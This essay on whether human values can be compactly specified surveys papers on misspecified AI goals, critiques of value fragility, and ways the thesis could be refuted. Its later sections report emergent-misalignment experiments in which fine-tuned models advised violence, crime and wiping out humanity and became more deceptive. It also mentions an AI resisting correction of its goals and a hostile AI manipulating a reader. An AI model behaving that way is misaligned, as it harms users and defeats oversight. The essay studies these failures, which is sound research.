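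The model's most important limitation for the argument from failed proposals is that it starts from a goal that omits something. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume $J < L$ because they think nobody can list everything people care about. They don't derive it, and their theorems don't determine how large $L$ is. If Frankena's list were complete, $L$ would be about eighteen, and a short goal could name every attribute. The model also treats each attribute as a number that the AI can already measure, so it can't show how long a definition of beauty would be. It supports step 3 of the argument, that an optimiser sacrifices what its goal leaves out, but it can't show that every compact specification leaves something out.

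The remedies in the same paper make omissions look less fatal. One is to hold the unnamed attributes at their current levels. In the table, an AI that maximises happiness while holding beauty at 3 achieves 99% of the best total, even though its goal does not include beauty. But it is hard to tell an AI to leave all the other attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them.

The other remedy is to let people change the goal as they see the results. Combined with the first remedy, this reaches the best possible outcome in the model, even if each goal names only the attribute where extra resources would currently do the most good and the one where they would do the least. Each goal is then short, but the whole series might not be. People must also know which attributes they currently care about most and be able to change the AI's goal whenever they like, which a powerful AI might resist.

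### Failures without an omission

Cross and colleagues prove that an AI's goal can be unsafe even when it includes every attribute people value. If the goal rises with each attribute, the AI will end on the frontier where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. But if the goal's weights are wrong enough, the AI can end anywhere on that frontier, including the point people like least. In one of their examples, a restaurant AI values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, yet spends its whole budget on as many bad meals as possible.

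How much value the AI loses by using the wrong weights depends on the shape of the constraint. In the table, counting happiness double loses only 3% of the value, and the AI gives up beauty altogether only if it weights happiness at least nineteen times as heavily as beauty. In the earlier example with $2a + b$ and $a + 2b$, a modest disagreement about weights lost half the value, because the two goods traded off at a constant rate and the AI had no reason to keep some of both.

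A goal can also fail because it includes something extra. Cross and colleagues describe a railway junction where an AI sets two switches, and where turning both trains makes them crash. The AI scores three of the four settings exactly as people do but gives the crash the highest score, so it crashes the trains. They prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. However small the allowed disagreement between the AI's values and people's, some goal within that limit has a narrow spike in score at the worst possible state, and a strong enough optimiser will find it. They note that such goals are not particularly natural and have not been shown to be likely.

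*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a less contrived case. If a goal assigns even a small reward to something useful only as a means, an AI may keep collecting that reward and never go on to the end the means was supposed to serve. This goal leaves nothing out, and removing the reward for the means would improve it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to a claim about length. They study AIs with a fixed goal that scores only outcomes, and identify conditions under which a sufficiently capable AI with such a goal causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Write $r^*$ for the designer's true preferences and $\hat r$ for the AI's goal. If the designer sends a message of $k$ bits, then

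$$k \ge I(r^*; \hat r),$$

where the right-hand side is the mutual information, the number of bits that the goal reveals about the true preferences. If a safe goal has to reveal a great deal, the message has to be long.

This is the right kind of result for the complexity-of-value thesis, but it depends on how varied people's preferences might have been. If the AI already knew that the designer had one of eight possible sets of preferences, three bits would be enough to pick out the right one exactly. Those three bits would not be a compact specification, because the AI would need full descriptions of the eight candidates to understand them. A theorem that requires a long message must assume a much wider range of candidates, and someone who believes in a simple core of value would dispute that assumption. The paper starts from the premise that human preferences are too complex to codify.

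Marklund and colleagues also find that the danger comes from competence. An untrained robot falls over and lies on the floor, whereas a superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal might rearrange the world. Under their conditions, limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable, even though the imperfect goal stays the same.

### Learned models of faces

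Grace asks how complex and fragile value is. The usual illustrations involve a writer spending an hour imagining how somebody might describe a good future badly, but she thinks a hundred people working on a description for a hundred years might get quite close. She also compares value with the human face. Someone writing down what a face looks like might forget the nostrils, but a machine-learning system trained on photographs makes faces that look right. Its mistakes are much smaller than leaving consciousness out of a description of a good future. Grace suspects that if an AI learned what human flourishing looks like in the same way, the result would be imperfect but not worthless.

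She is arguing against the claim that human value is fragile. Her argument does little to show that human value has a short description, since a description that took a hundred people a century to write would be as far from compact as a trained network.

Her critics answered that generating typical faces is the wrong test. An AI that uses a learned model of value as its goal looks for the outcome that scores highest, so the right comparison is the image that a face-recognising network rates as most face-like. Researchers searching for such images have often found grotesque patterns that no person would mistake for a face.

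An invented example shows why both sides can cite the same network. Suppose it scores a million images and gets only ten wrong, all meaningless patterns that it rates above every real face. A random pick will land on one of the ten once in 100,000 tries on average, but a program that searches for the highest score will pick one every time. These ten images do the same damage as the thin spike in Cross and colleagues' theorem, and a very low error rate doesn't protect against them.

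One of Grace's defenders replied that modern image generators produce images that are both likely and a good match for the request, rather than searching for the highest score, and that an AI could choose plans in a similar way. A critic objected that this gives up quality for typicality. A system that stays close to what it has seen may be unable to plan anything very new, and most good futures would probably look strange to us. Neither had such a planning system to test.

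Grace's other doubt concerns time. An imperfect goal is most dangerous if the AI takes over suddenly and keeps that goal forever. If AIs gain influence gradually, people can correct them as they go, just as laws and social pressure already correct companies and individuals whose aims differ from everyone else's. The outcome then depends on whether the corrections keep up with the AIs' growing influence, which is an empirical question that thought experiments about a finished specification don't settle.

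### Fragile under which process

The AI researcher Alex Turner describes fragility as how much worse the outcome becomes, by human standards, when somebody changes the motives of whoever is shaping the future. This depends on the kind of change and on the process that turns motives into outcomes. He thinks much of this debate is confused because people treat fragility as a property of value alone. Two people can agree about what is valuable and still disagree about fragility, because one imagines a single all-powerful maximiser and the other imagines a society of limited AIs that people keep adjusting.

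The million images illustrate his point. A quantiliser is a proposed kind of AI that picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of taking the best one. If it picks from the top 1%, which is 10,000 images, it has a one in a thousand chance of choosing one of the ten bad ones. A maximiser using the same network, with the same errors, chooses a bad one every time. Cross and colleagues likewise recommend research on quantilisers, because they doubt that testing an AI's values before deployment will be enough.

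In reply to Turner, another researcher said he would rather leave the process out and ask which measure of distance between values makes them fragile. Two goals that seem nearly identical to us may be far apart in the concepts an AI uses, or vice versa. This clarification is useful because "slightly wrong" means little until somebody says how to measure it. But the harm an error does still depends on the process, since a distance that is harmless for a quantiliser can be disastrous for a maximiser.

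### Whether people's values are fragile relative to each other

Carlsmith notices that the usual argument for fragility applies to people as well as AI. Two sets of values can agree about familiar situations and disagree about extreme ones. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares them to train lines near San Francisco that share a track through the city and then end up on opposite sides of the map. A powerful optimiser pushes the world into the extreme situations, where the values disagree. If that ruins the future whenever an AI's values differ slightly from ours, the same should happen whenever one person's values differ slightly from another's.

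People do differ in such ways. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with life in an experience machine, futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless. Even hedonists might disagree on reflection about the best kind of pleasure, and then each would regard the others' perfect universe as a waste. Taken far enough, the argument would lead someone to trust nobody else with the future, and perhaps not even their own future self, since reading another book could change their values.

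One reply is that people would converge on the same values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. Another is that fragility is weaker than the general argument suggests. He leans partly this way, since he expects that a great many people, given complete control, would produce something far better than a universe of paperclips. If so, small differences in values are not always fatal, and anyone who thinks they would be fatal in an AI needs to explain why an AI's differences would be worse. There may be a good explanation, since people share bodies, genes and upbringings that an AI lacks, but it has to rest on facts about people and AIs that the general argument doesn't supply.

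Some values are not fragile in this sense. A person who cares only about preventing suffering would be nearly as satisfied with a universe of paperclips as with a universe of rocks. An AI that had strange goals but also cared a little about what people wanted might leave them a great deal, if it could spare the resources from its other goals.

### Narrow targets and catastrophes

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that, on many moral views, only a narrow range of possible futures is nearly as good as the best. One reason is that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as how many beings exist, how well their lives go and whether they treat each other justly. If there are five factors, a future that scores 80% on each has only $0.8^5$, or 33%, of the best possible value. A civilisation that seemed wonderful to its inhabitants could fall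 far short because of one unnoticed moral mistake.

The main objection is that other moral views are much easier to satisfy. If value levels off once everybody has a long, free and happy life, then many futures are close to the best, and a civilisation that fills the galaxy is hardly better than one that doesn't expand. How many futures are close to the best therefore depends on which moral view is right.

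A narrow target can also have a short description. For a hedonist who wants as much pleasure as possible, nearly every future is far from the best one, including futures full of reasonably happy people. Yet hedonism may be a very short theory. So even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right, the fragility of human value doesn't show that it is complex.

Missing the best future is also very different from causing a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues set their threshold for catastrophe no higher than what people could expect if the AI did nothing useful at all. Yudkowsky's truth condition uses a share of the best possible outcome, so a future can be far above the first threshold and far below the second. If the present world is worth 1 and the best possible future is worth a million, an AI that produced a future worth a thousand would have improved the world a thousandfold while achieving 0.1%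 of what was possible. Its specification would have failed by Yudkowsky's standard, even if the required share were only 20%.

Step 4 of the argument from failed proposals calls the outcomes "unacceptable", which could refer to either standard. Most people would say that people lying motionless on the ground in permanent bliss are worse off than people today, so that case doesn't depend on which standard is used, but Sutton's complaint against Goertzel does. Suppose an AI made everyone happy, free and long-lived, but used the old forests for something else. Most people would regret losing the forests but still prefer that world to this one. Whether the AI's specification failed depends on how much of the possible value was in the forests, and nobody has a way to measure that.

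## What would refute the thesis

According to the complexity-of-value thesis, no adequate compact specification of human value exists, so a single example would refute it. But critics and defenders could keep arguing about whether a given proposal qualifies unless they agree beforehand on what such a specification has to do.

### What a counterexample must do

Under Yudkowsky's truth condition, a counterexample must fit within a stated limit, such as one page of Python with every term defined. It must also be direct, practical to run, and adequate, meaning that the outcome that scores highest for a very powerful AI passes a stated standard. People must be able to know all this before they switch the AI on.

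The length limit needs a rule for what counts towards it. A Python program that imported a trained language model could define happiness in one line, so anything specific to human values has to count, wherever it is stored. Knowledge that the AI would have anyway is harder to classify. A goal of making diamonds can use the AI's own concept of a carbon atom, which the AI needs for physics. But a powerful AI would also need a concept of friendship to predict what people do. If a goal could use that concept without adding to its length, Frankena's eighty words might already be a compact specification.

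In Arbital's account of the thesis, the AI has to do the right things "without further looking at humans". So its goal is indirect if the AI could not determine what to pursue when cut off from people, and from all records of them, on the day it starts.

Nobody can safely test whether a proposed goal is adequate, since that would mean letting a very powerful AI pursue it. Anyone who offers a short description of human value as a counterexample would therefore have to argue which outcome scores highest under it.

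### Who judges the outcome

If a specification passes only when everyone alive approves of the outcome it ranks highest, the thesis is almost certainly true, because no outcome pleases everyone. If one person's approval is enough, the thesis could easily be false. A convinced hedonist might approve of a universe of blissful minds, which would refute the thesis if somebody could define pleasure briefly.

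A sensible threshold lies somewhere in between, and some long specification must be able to pass it. If even a million pages of careful detail would fail to satisfy nine judges in ten, then the failure of a one-page specification shows only that the judges disagree.

The judges also need a standard they can apply. "Enough of the possible value" is a share of the best possible future, which nobody can describe. The judges could instead compare the outcome with a few alternatives written down beforehand, such as the present world continuing for another thousand years. This would be cruder than Yudkowsky's standard, but neither side could adjust it after seeing the proposal.

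### A short theory that people accept on reflection

One possible counterexample is a short moral theory that persuades nearly everyone who thinks about it carefully. In the comments on *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a LessWrong post by Wei Dai, a reader with some involvement in academic philosophy complained that the site gave almost no chance to the view that value is simple. The reader thought this view fit well with moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. In a survey of philosophers, 56.3% accepted or leaned towards realism and 27.7% anti-realism. Another reader found that the gap was much smaller among specialists in metaethics, at 42.5% to 38.2%. The survey is weak evidence that value has a short description, because a realist can believe in twenty separate goods.

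It also matters how people come to accept the theory. A commenter on the same post imagines a hostile AI posting a story online that inspires a reader to adopt moral premises that suit the AI. The reader has reflected and changed her mind, but she hasn't discovered what she really valued.

Another commenter proposes two checks. The first is whether the story contained falsehoods or gave a misleading picture of what is likely. The second is whether almost all of the people the reader could have become by hearing other moral arguments would regard the actual reader as having turned into something alien. If they would, her acceptance shouldn't count. A short theory would pass this second check if people came to accept it by many different routes, rather than only after reading a particular book.

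Such a theory would still need definitions for its terms. If people accepted it but kept wanting other things, it would count only against the version of the thesis about what is really valuable.

### A simple goal whose best outcome happens to be good

Dai describes another way for a short goal to succeed. He imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human being and one more, a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", which matters far more to him than any of his other goals. While orgasmium is out of reach, the alien behaves much like anyone else. If he passed on his values to a superintelligent AI, it would turn nearly everything into orgasmium. An AI with only the extra desire would do almost the same. The alien's values are at least as complicated as ours, yet one simple goal would get him nearly everything he wants.

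Dai suspects that people may be in a similar position. Most human values don't seem to scale well with resources. Having good friends, for example, doesn't require the resources of a galaxy. If only a few values scale well, an AI with just those values might achieve almost everything that people want.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose that ten ordinary values each need one unit of resources, after which each is worth 10 and can't be worth more. One further value is worth 1 for every unit spent on it, without limit. With $R$ units available, the best plan spends 10 on the ordinary values and the rest on the last one, for a total of

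$$100 + (R - 10) = R + 90.$$

An AI that pursues only the last value achieves $R$, so its share of the best total is $R/(R+90)$. That share is 53% if $R$ is 100, 92% if $R$ is 1,000, and over 99.99% if $R$ is a million. Whether this short goal meets a 90% standard therefore depends on $R$, which would be too small on a small planet but large enough across a galaxy.

Dai points out that this depends on values adding up. If the last value is worth something only when people also have the other ten, an AI that pursues it alone achieves nothing of value, and its goal must include the other ten too. The losses must also stay small. Suffering could grow with resources just as pleasure does, and an AI that ignored it might create a great deal of it.

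In the million-unit future, everyone loses friendship, freedom and the other ordinary values because the AI sacrifices them, and by the example's arithmetic, this is a loss of less than 0.01%. Anyone who finds that absurd rejects the assumption that values add up this way. Dai presents the idea only as a possibility worth investigating, and says he doesn't know whether our values are like this.

### A short rule behind the many goods

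More recently, Q Home (2025) looked for simplicity in what people are able to care about. In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home argues that human comprehension limits human values, because people can't have come to value things they could neither understand nor affect. People are likely to care about a diamond they can see and hold, less likely to care about its individual atoms, and least likely to care about quantum entanglements between those atoms and other objects. Q Home thinks a few simple properties, such as moving slowly and smoothly and having few parts, determine how easy something is to comprehend.

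One commenter objects that people pursued delicious food for millennia without understanding food chemistry or how the brain works. Q Home replies that they understood how food behaves in normal circumstances, which is all the principle requires. But Q Home concedes that some judgments, such as whether a song is beautiful, depend on "inscrutable brain machinery". Another commenter points out that something simple in an AI's language of description might be complicated in a human one.

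Even if Q Home is right, the principle only narrows what people might value. Suppose nobody can care about anything that takes more than 200 bits to describe. That leaves about $2^{201}$ possible descriptions, and picking out a thousand actual values from them could take as much as 200,000 bits, or 25,000 bytes.

Q Home has a more limited aim, an AI that does particular tasks and leaves alone whatever people could care about. The AI doesn't need to know which of those things they do care about. If people ask it to make all cars pink, it is allowed to use paint, but not to move droplets of water through the air to create the illusion of pink cars. An AI like that could be useful without any description of human value, so its success wouldn't refute the thesis.

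Another reader of the post asks whether human values could resemble the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from a very short rule. The rule starts with $z = 0$ and repeatedly replaces $z$ with $z^2 + c$. A number $c$ belongs to the set if $z$ stays bounded. If a similarly short rule generated human values, their Kolmogorov complexity would be very low, although satisfying them would still require getting many details right.

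Somebody who claimed to have found the rule for human values could support the claim by predicting people's verdicts. Suppose the rule is an 80-byte program, which is 640 bits. There are fewer than $2^{641}$ programs of at most that length. If the verdicts on $n$ yes-or-no questions were independent coin tosses, the chance that any of those programs matched all of them would be below

$$\frac{2^{641}}{2^n} = 2^{641-n}.$$

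The chance that any rule of 80 bytes or less would match 700 independent, random yes-or-no answers is at most $2^{-59}$, or about one in $6 \times 10^{17}$. So an 80-byte rule that reproduced people's verdicts on 700 varied moral questions would be a real discovery, even if its author had seen all the answers while writing it. Real verdicts are related to one another, so the test would need more than 700 questions. To refute the thesis, the rule would also have to be right about the strange outcomes that a powerful optimiser would seek out.

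### Indirect specifications

Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to aim for what better-informed people would want, might fit on a page. The thesis excludes it by definition, which can look like cheating. A variant of Kolmogorov complexity explains why it isn't. The conditional complexity $K(v \mid H)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $v$ when it receives $H$ as an input, without having to contain it. Let $H$ be a complete description of humanity and $v$ a complete description of what people value. A working one-page version of coherent extrapolated volition would show that $K(v \mid H)$ is at most a page. But apart from a small overhead,

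$$K(v) \le K(H) + K(v \mid H),$$

so $v$ itself could still be nearly as complex as humanity. "Recite the phone book" is only four words, but that doesn't make the phone book short.

Nobody has yet found a simple rule that would take in observations of people and return their true values, or even a good goal for an AI with a limited task. Arbital lists this as an unsolved problem. If someone solved it, the thesis would matter much less in practice, but it would still be true.

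The boundary between direct and indirect goals isn't always clear. One reader took a "meta" solution to mean an AI that carries a detailed model of a human being, perhaps molecule by molecule, and keeps consulting it. Such an AI could be cut off from everyone and still have its goal, so by the earlier test the goal is direct. But the goal isn't a counterexample to the thesis, because the model would be enormous and so not a short description.

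### Whether the exclusions make the thesis unfalsifiable

Anyone can protect a thesis from refutation by adding an exception each time a counterexample appears. Yudkowsky stated his exceptions in advance, and there are good reasons for some of them. Excluding indirect goals keeps the thesis about value itself, not methods of learning it. Excluding absurd amounts of computation keeps it relevant to people who might build an AI. These exceptions narrow the thesis, but a page of code could still refute it.

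"Enough" is harder to define, because a short specification that achieved half of the possible value would pass Yudkowsky's 20% threshold but fail his 90% one. Choosing a threshold before looking at proposals would solve this.

The requirement that people can reliably know a specification works could make the thesis unfalsifiable. If a one-page specification survived ten years of determined criticism, a defender of the thesis could still say that a fatal objection might turn up in the eleventh. That caution may be wise when deciding whether to run the AI, but it applies equally to a million-page specification. If no amount of scrutiny is enough, every specification fails, and the thesis is no longer about length. A fair test would require the same confidence in a short specification as in a long one.

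The Arbital commenter who discussed committing to a goal of making diamonds doubts that any of this matters in practice. The commenter thinks the practical question is whether what people want is so simple, and their confidence in it so high, that they are ready to commit irrevocably to a written specification in the near future, which they obviously aren't. The commenter isn't convinced that policy should depend on exactly how complex value is beyond that.

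A reply on the same page describes when it might. If people were uncertain only about humanity's long-term future, and had simple, robust ways to tell good results from catastrophes on modest jobs, they could build an AI that did only modest jobs and leave the long-term question for later. But it may be hard to get an AI to paint all the cars pink without also filling the galaxies with pink cars, or to pause when somebody presses the pause button. In that case, people would face the problem of specifying what they want even when building an AI for modest jobs.

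The commenter is right that refuting the thesis need not change what anyone does. If somebody published a correct page of code describing human value tomorrow, sensible people would still refuse to run it for years. The reply raises the question of how long a safe description of a limited task, such as painting a car, would be. The failed proposals hardly address this, because smiles, pleasure and growth were all goals for the whole future.

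### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Researchers can partly test Yudkowsky's claim that ethics has no simple core, because it implies that good behaviour on a few moral problems won't reliably carry over to very different ones. Since 2025, researchers have found that training a language model on one narrow topic can change its conduct on many others, which at first sight suggests that the model has something like a core.

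In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not arise when Betley's team trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

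Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on code wasn't essential to produce misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on the wrong answers about car maintenance, the model advised a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a numerical reward for bad answers, also produced misalignment. Since a number conveys so little information, they concluded that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains a representation of it. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the misalignment.

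Others have since found the effect in more models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that all four models it tested gave less aligned answers after training on insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found that deception increased the most, by 23.1 percentage points. That fits the idea that handing over insecure code without saying that it is insecure is a kind of deception.

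### Explanations of the effect

One explanation is that the model learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of character, and that bad examples strengthen the villainous ones. To look for such characters, Wang and colleagues broke down the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features, each a direction in the space of possible activity. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", had a particularly strong effect. Increasing it made the original model misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

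In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced persona features to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Increasing a single feature made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

In a model with 14 billion parameters, Nadaf found a small set of directions associated with reckless characters before any harmful training. Removing those directions during training on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so Nadaf hadn't separated that behaviour from the general tendency. In Nadaf's training runs on code, the teaching version also led to at least as much misconduct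 as the plain insecure version, unlike in the original experiment.

Another explanation is that narrow training wears away the model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw similar misconduct in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) treats the question as open, because the evidence for each explanation comes from different models and data.

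### What the experiments say about a simple core

If a single variable controlled how good or evil a language model is, all kinds of misconduct should increase together. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and flattery. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible change), the average shift ranged from 0.001 in one model to 0.565 in another.

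A model's score on Betley's eight questions accounted for about 60% of the variation in its pattern of misconduct. Of the many pairs of trained models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misconduct. There does seem to be a shared tendency, but much of the behaviour varies separately. Other AI models did the grading, and the worst-affected model had also become less capable, so some of its apparent misconduct may have been incompetence.

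The opposite experiment is more directly relevant to Yudkowsky's claim. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a small model that gave unsafe answers to over 90% of harmful requests. They trained copies of it on 1,000 examples. Half of these were good responses to a single kind of harmful request, either for harassment or for illegal acts. Even the least improved copy gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often on a broad safety test, so good conduct on one kind of request had spread to others.

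Del Pinal and colleagues produced the good responses from four written sets of principles, based on consequentialism, duty, virtue and obedience to humans. Copies of the model trained on different sets differed in how much they agreed with various ethical statements. For example, copies trained on consequentialist refusals to help with harassment agreed more with utilitarian statements. The effect was weaker for obedience. The researchers conclude that narrow training can bring out a specific ethical character rather than simply activating a general wish to be good.

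These experiments count against a strong version of Yudkowsky's claim, on which training a model on one moral problem wouldn't help it with the next. They are only weak evidence against the version he needs, which is about problems nobody has written about, such as those an AI would face if it reshaped a galaxy. The model had read about weapons, fraud and bullying before the researchers trained it on harassment, so the test problems weren't unfamiliar in his sense.

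### Why a direction in a model is not a short description

Picking out one of Wang and colleagues' 2.1 million features takes about 21 bits, or less than three bytes. If researchers found a feature for goodness as powerful as the one for toxic characters, they might seem to have found a three-byte specification of value.

However, a feature's number is useless without the model. Even the direction itself is only a list of amounts by which to change each part of the model's activity, and what those changes mean depends on the rest of the model. In Nadaf's model, a direction has 5,120 numbers, which take up about 10 kilobytes at two bytes each. The model's 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes at the same precision. In the earlier notation, researchers would have found that $K(v \mid M)$ is small, where $M$ is the trained model, but $K(v)$ could still be very large.

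An AI also couldn't safely take a direction as its goal and push it to the extreme. Wang and colleagues had to limit how far they increased each feature because larger increases made the model incoherent too often.

The same distinction applies to *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), which found that large models trained on roughly the single principle "do what's best for humanity" became harmless assistants, although longer lists of principles gave finer control. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) observes that a model fills in the meaning of such a principle from its training data. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) reports that Kundu and Bai's company, Anthropic, has since moved to a 79-page constitution, published in January 2026.

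### Possible findings and what they would settle

The table separates three claims: Yudkowsky's 2016 thesis about short, direct and knowable goals; the older claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity; and the claim that ethics has no simple core.

| Possible finding | What it would refute or support |
|---|---|
| A page of code, with all terms defined, whose best outcome passes a standard fixed in advance | Refutes the 2016 thesis; exact human values could still have high Kolmogorov complexity |
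| People who reflect in many different ways all accept one short, fully defined theory | Refutes the older claim about reflective values, but not about present wants; refutes the 2016 thesis if the theory's best outcome also passes |
| Only one easily defined value keeps growing with resources, values add up, and the losses stay small | Refutes the 2016 thesis for very large futures, but not the older claim |
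| A short, practical rule predicts people's verdicts on thousands of varied new cases | Strong evidence against the older claim and for a simple core; refutes the 2016 thesis only if the rule also holds in extreme cases |
| A short program finds human values by re-running evolution | Refutes the older claim, but not the 2016 thesis |
| Coherent extrapolated volition, or another indirect goal, works | Refutes none of the three, but makes them less important in practice |
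| Models with different narrow moral training agree with each other and behave well on truly unfamiliar problems | Evidence for a simple core, but not a short description of it |
| Every proposal on a list fixed in advance fails, including those that name all the familiar goods | Some support for the 2016 thesis |
| A general method produces a counterexample to any short definition of friendship or another essential good | Strong support for the 2016 thesis |
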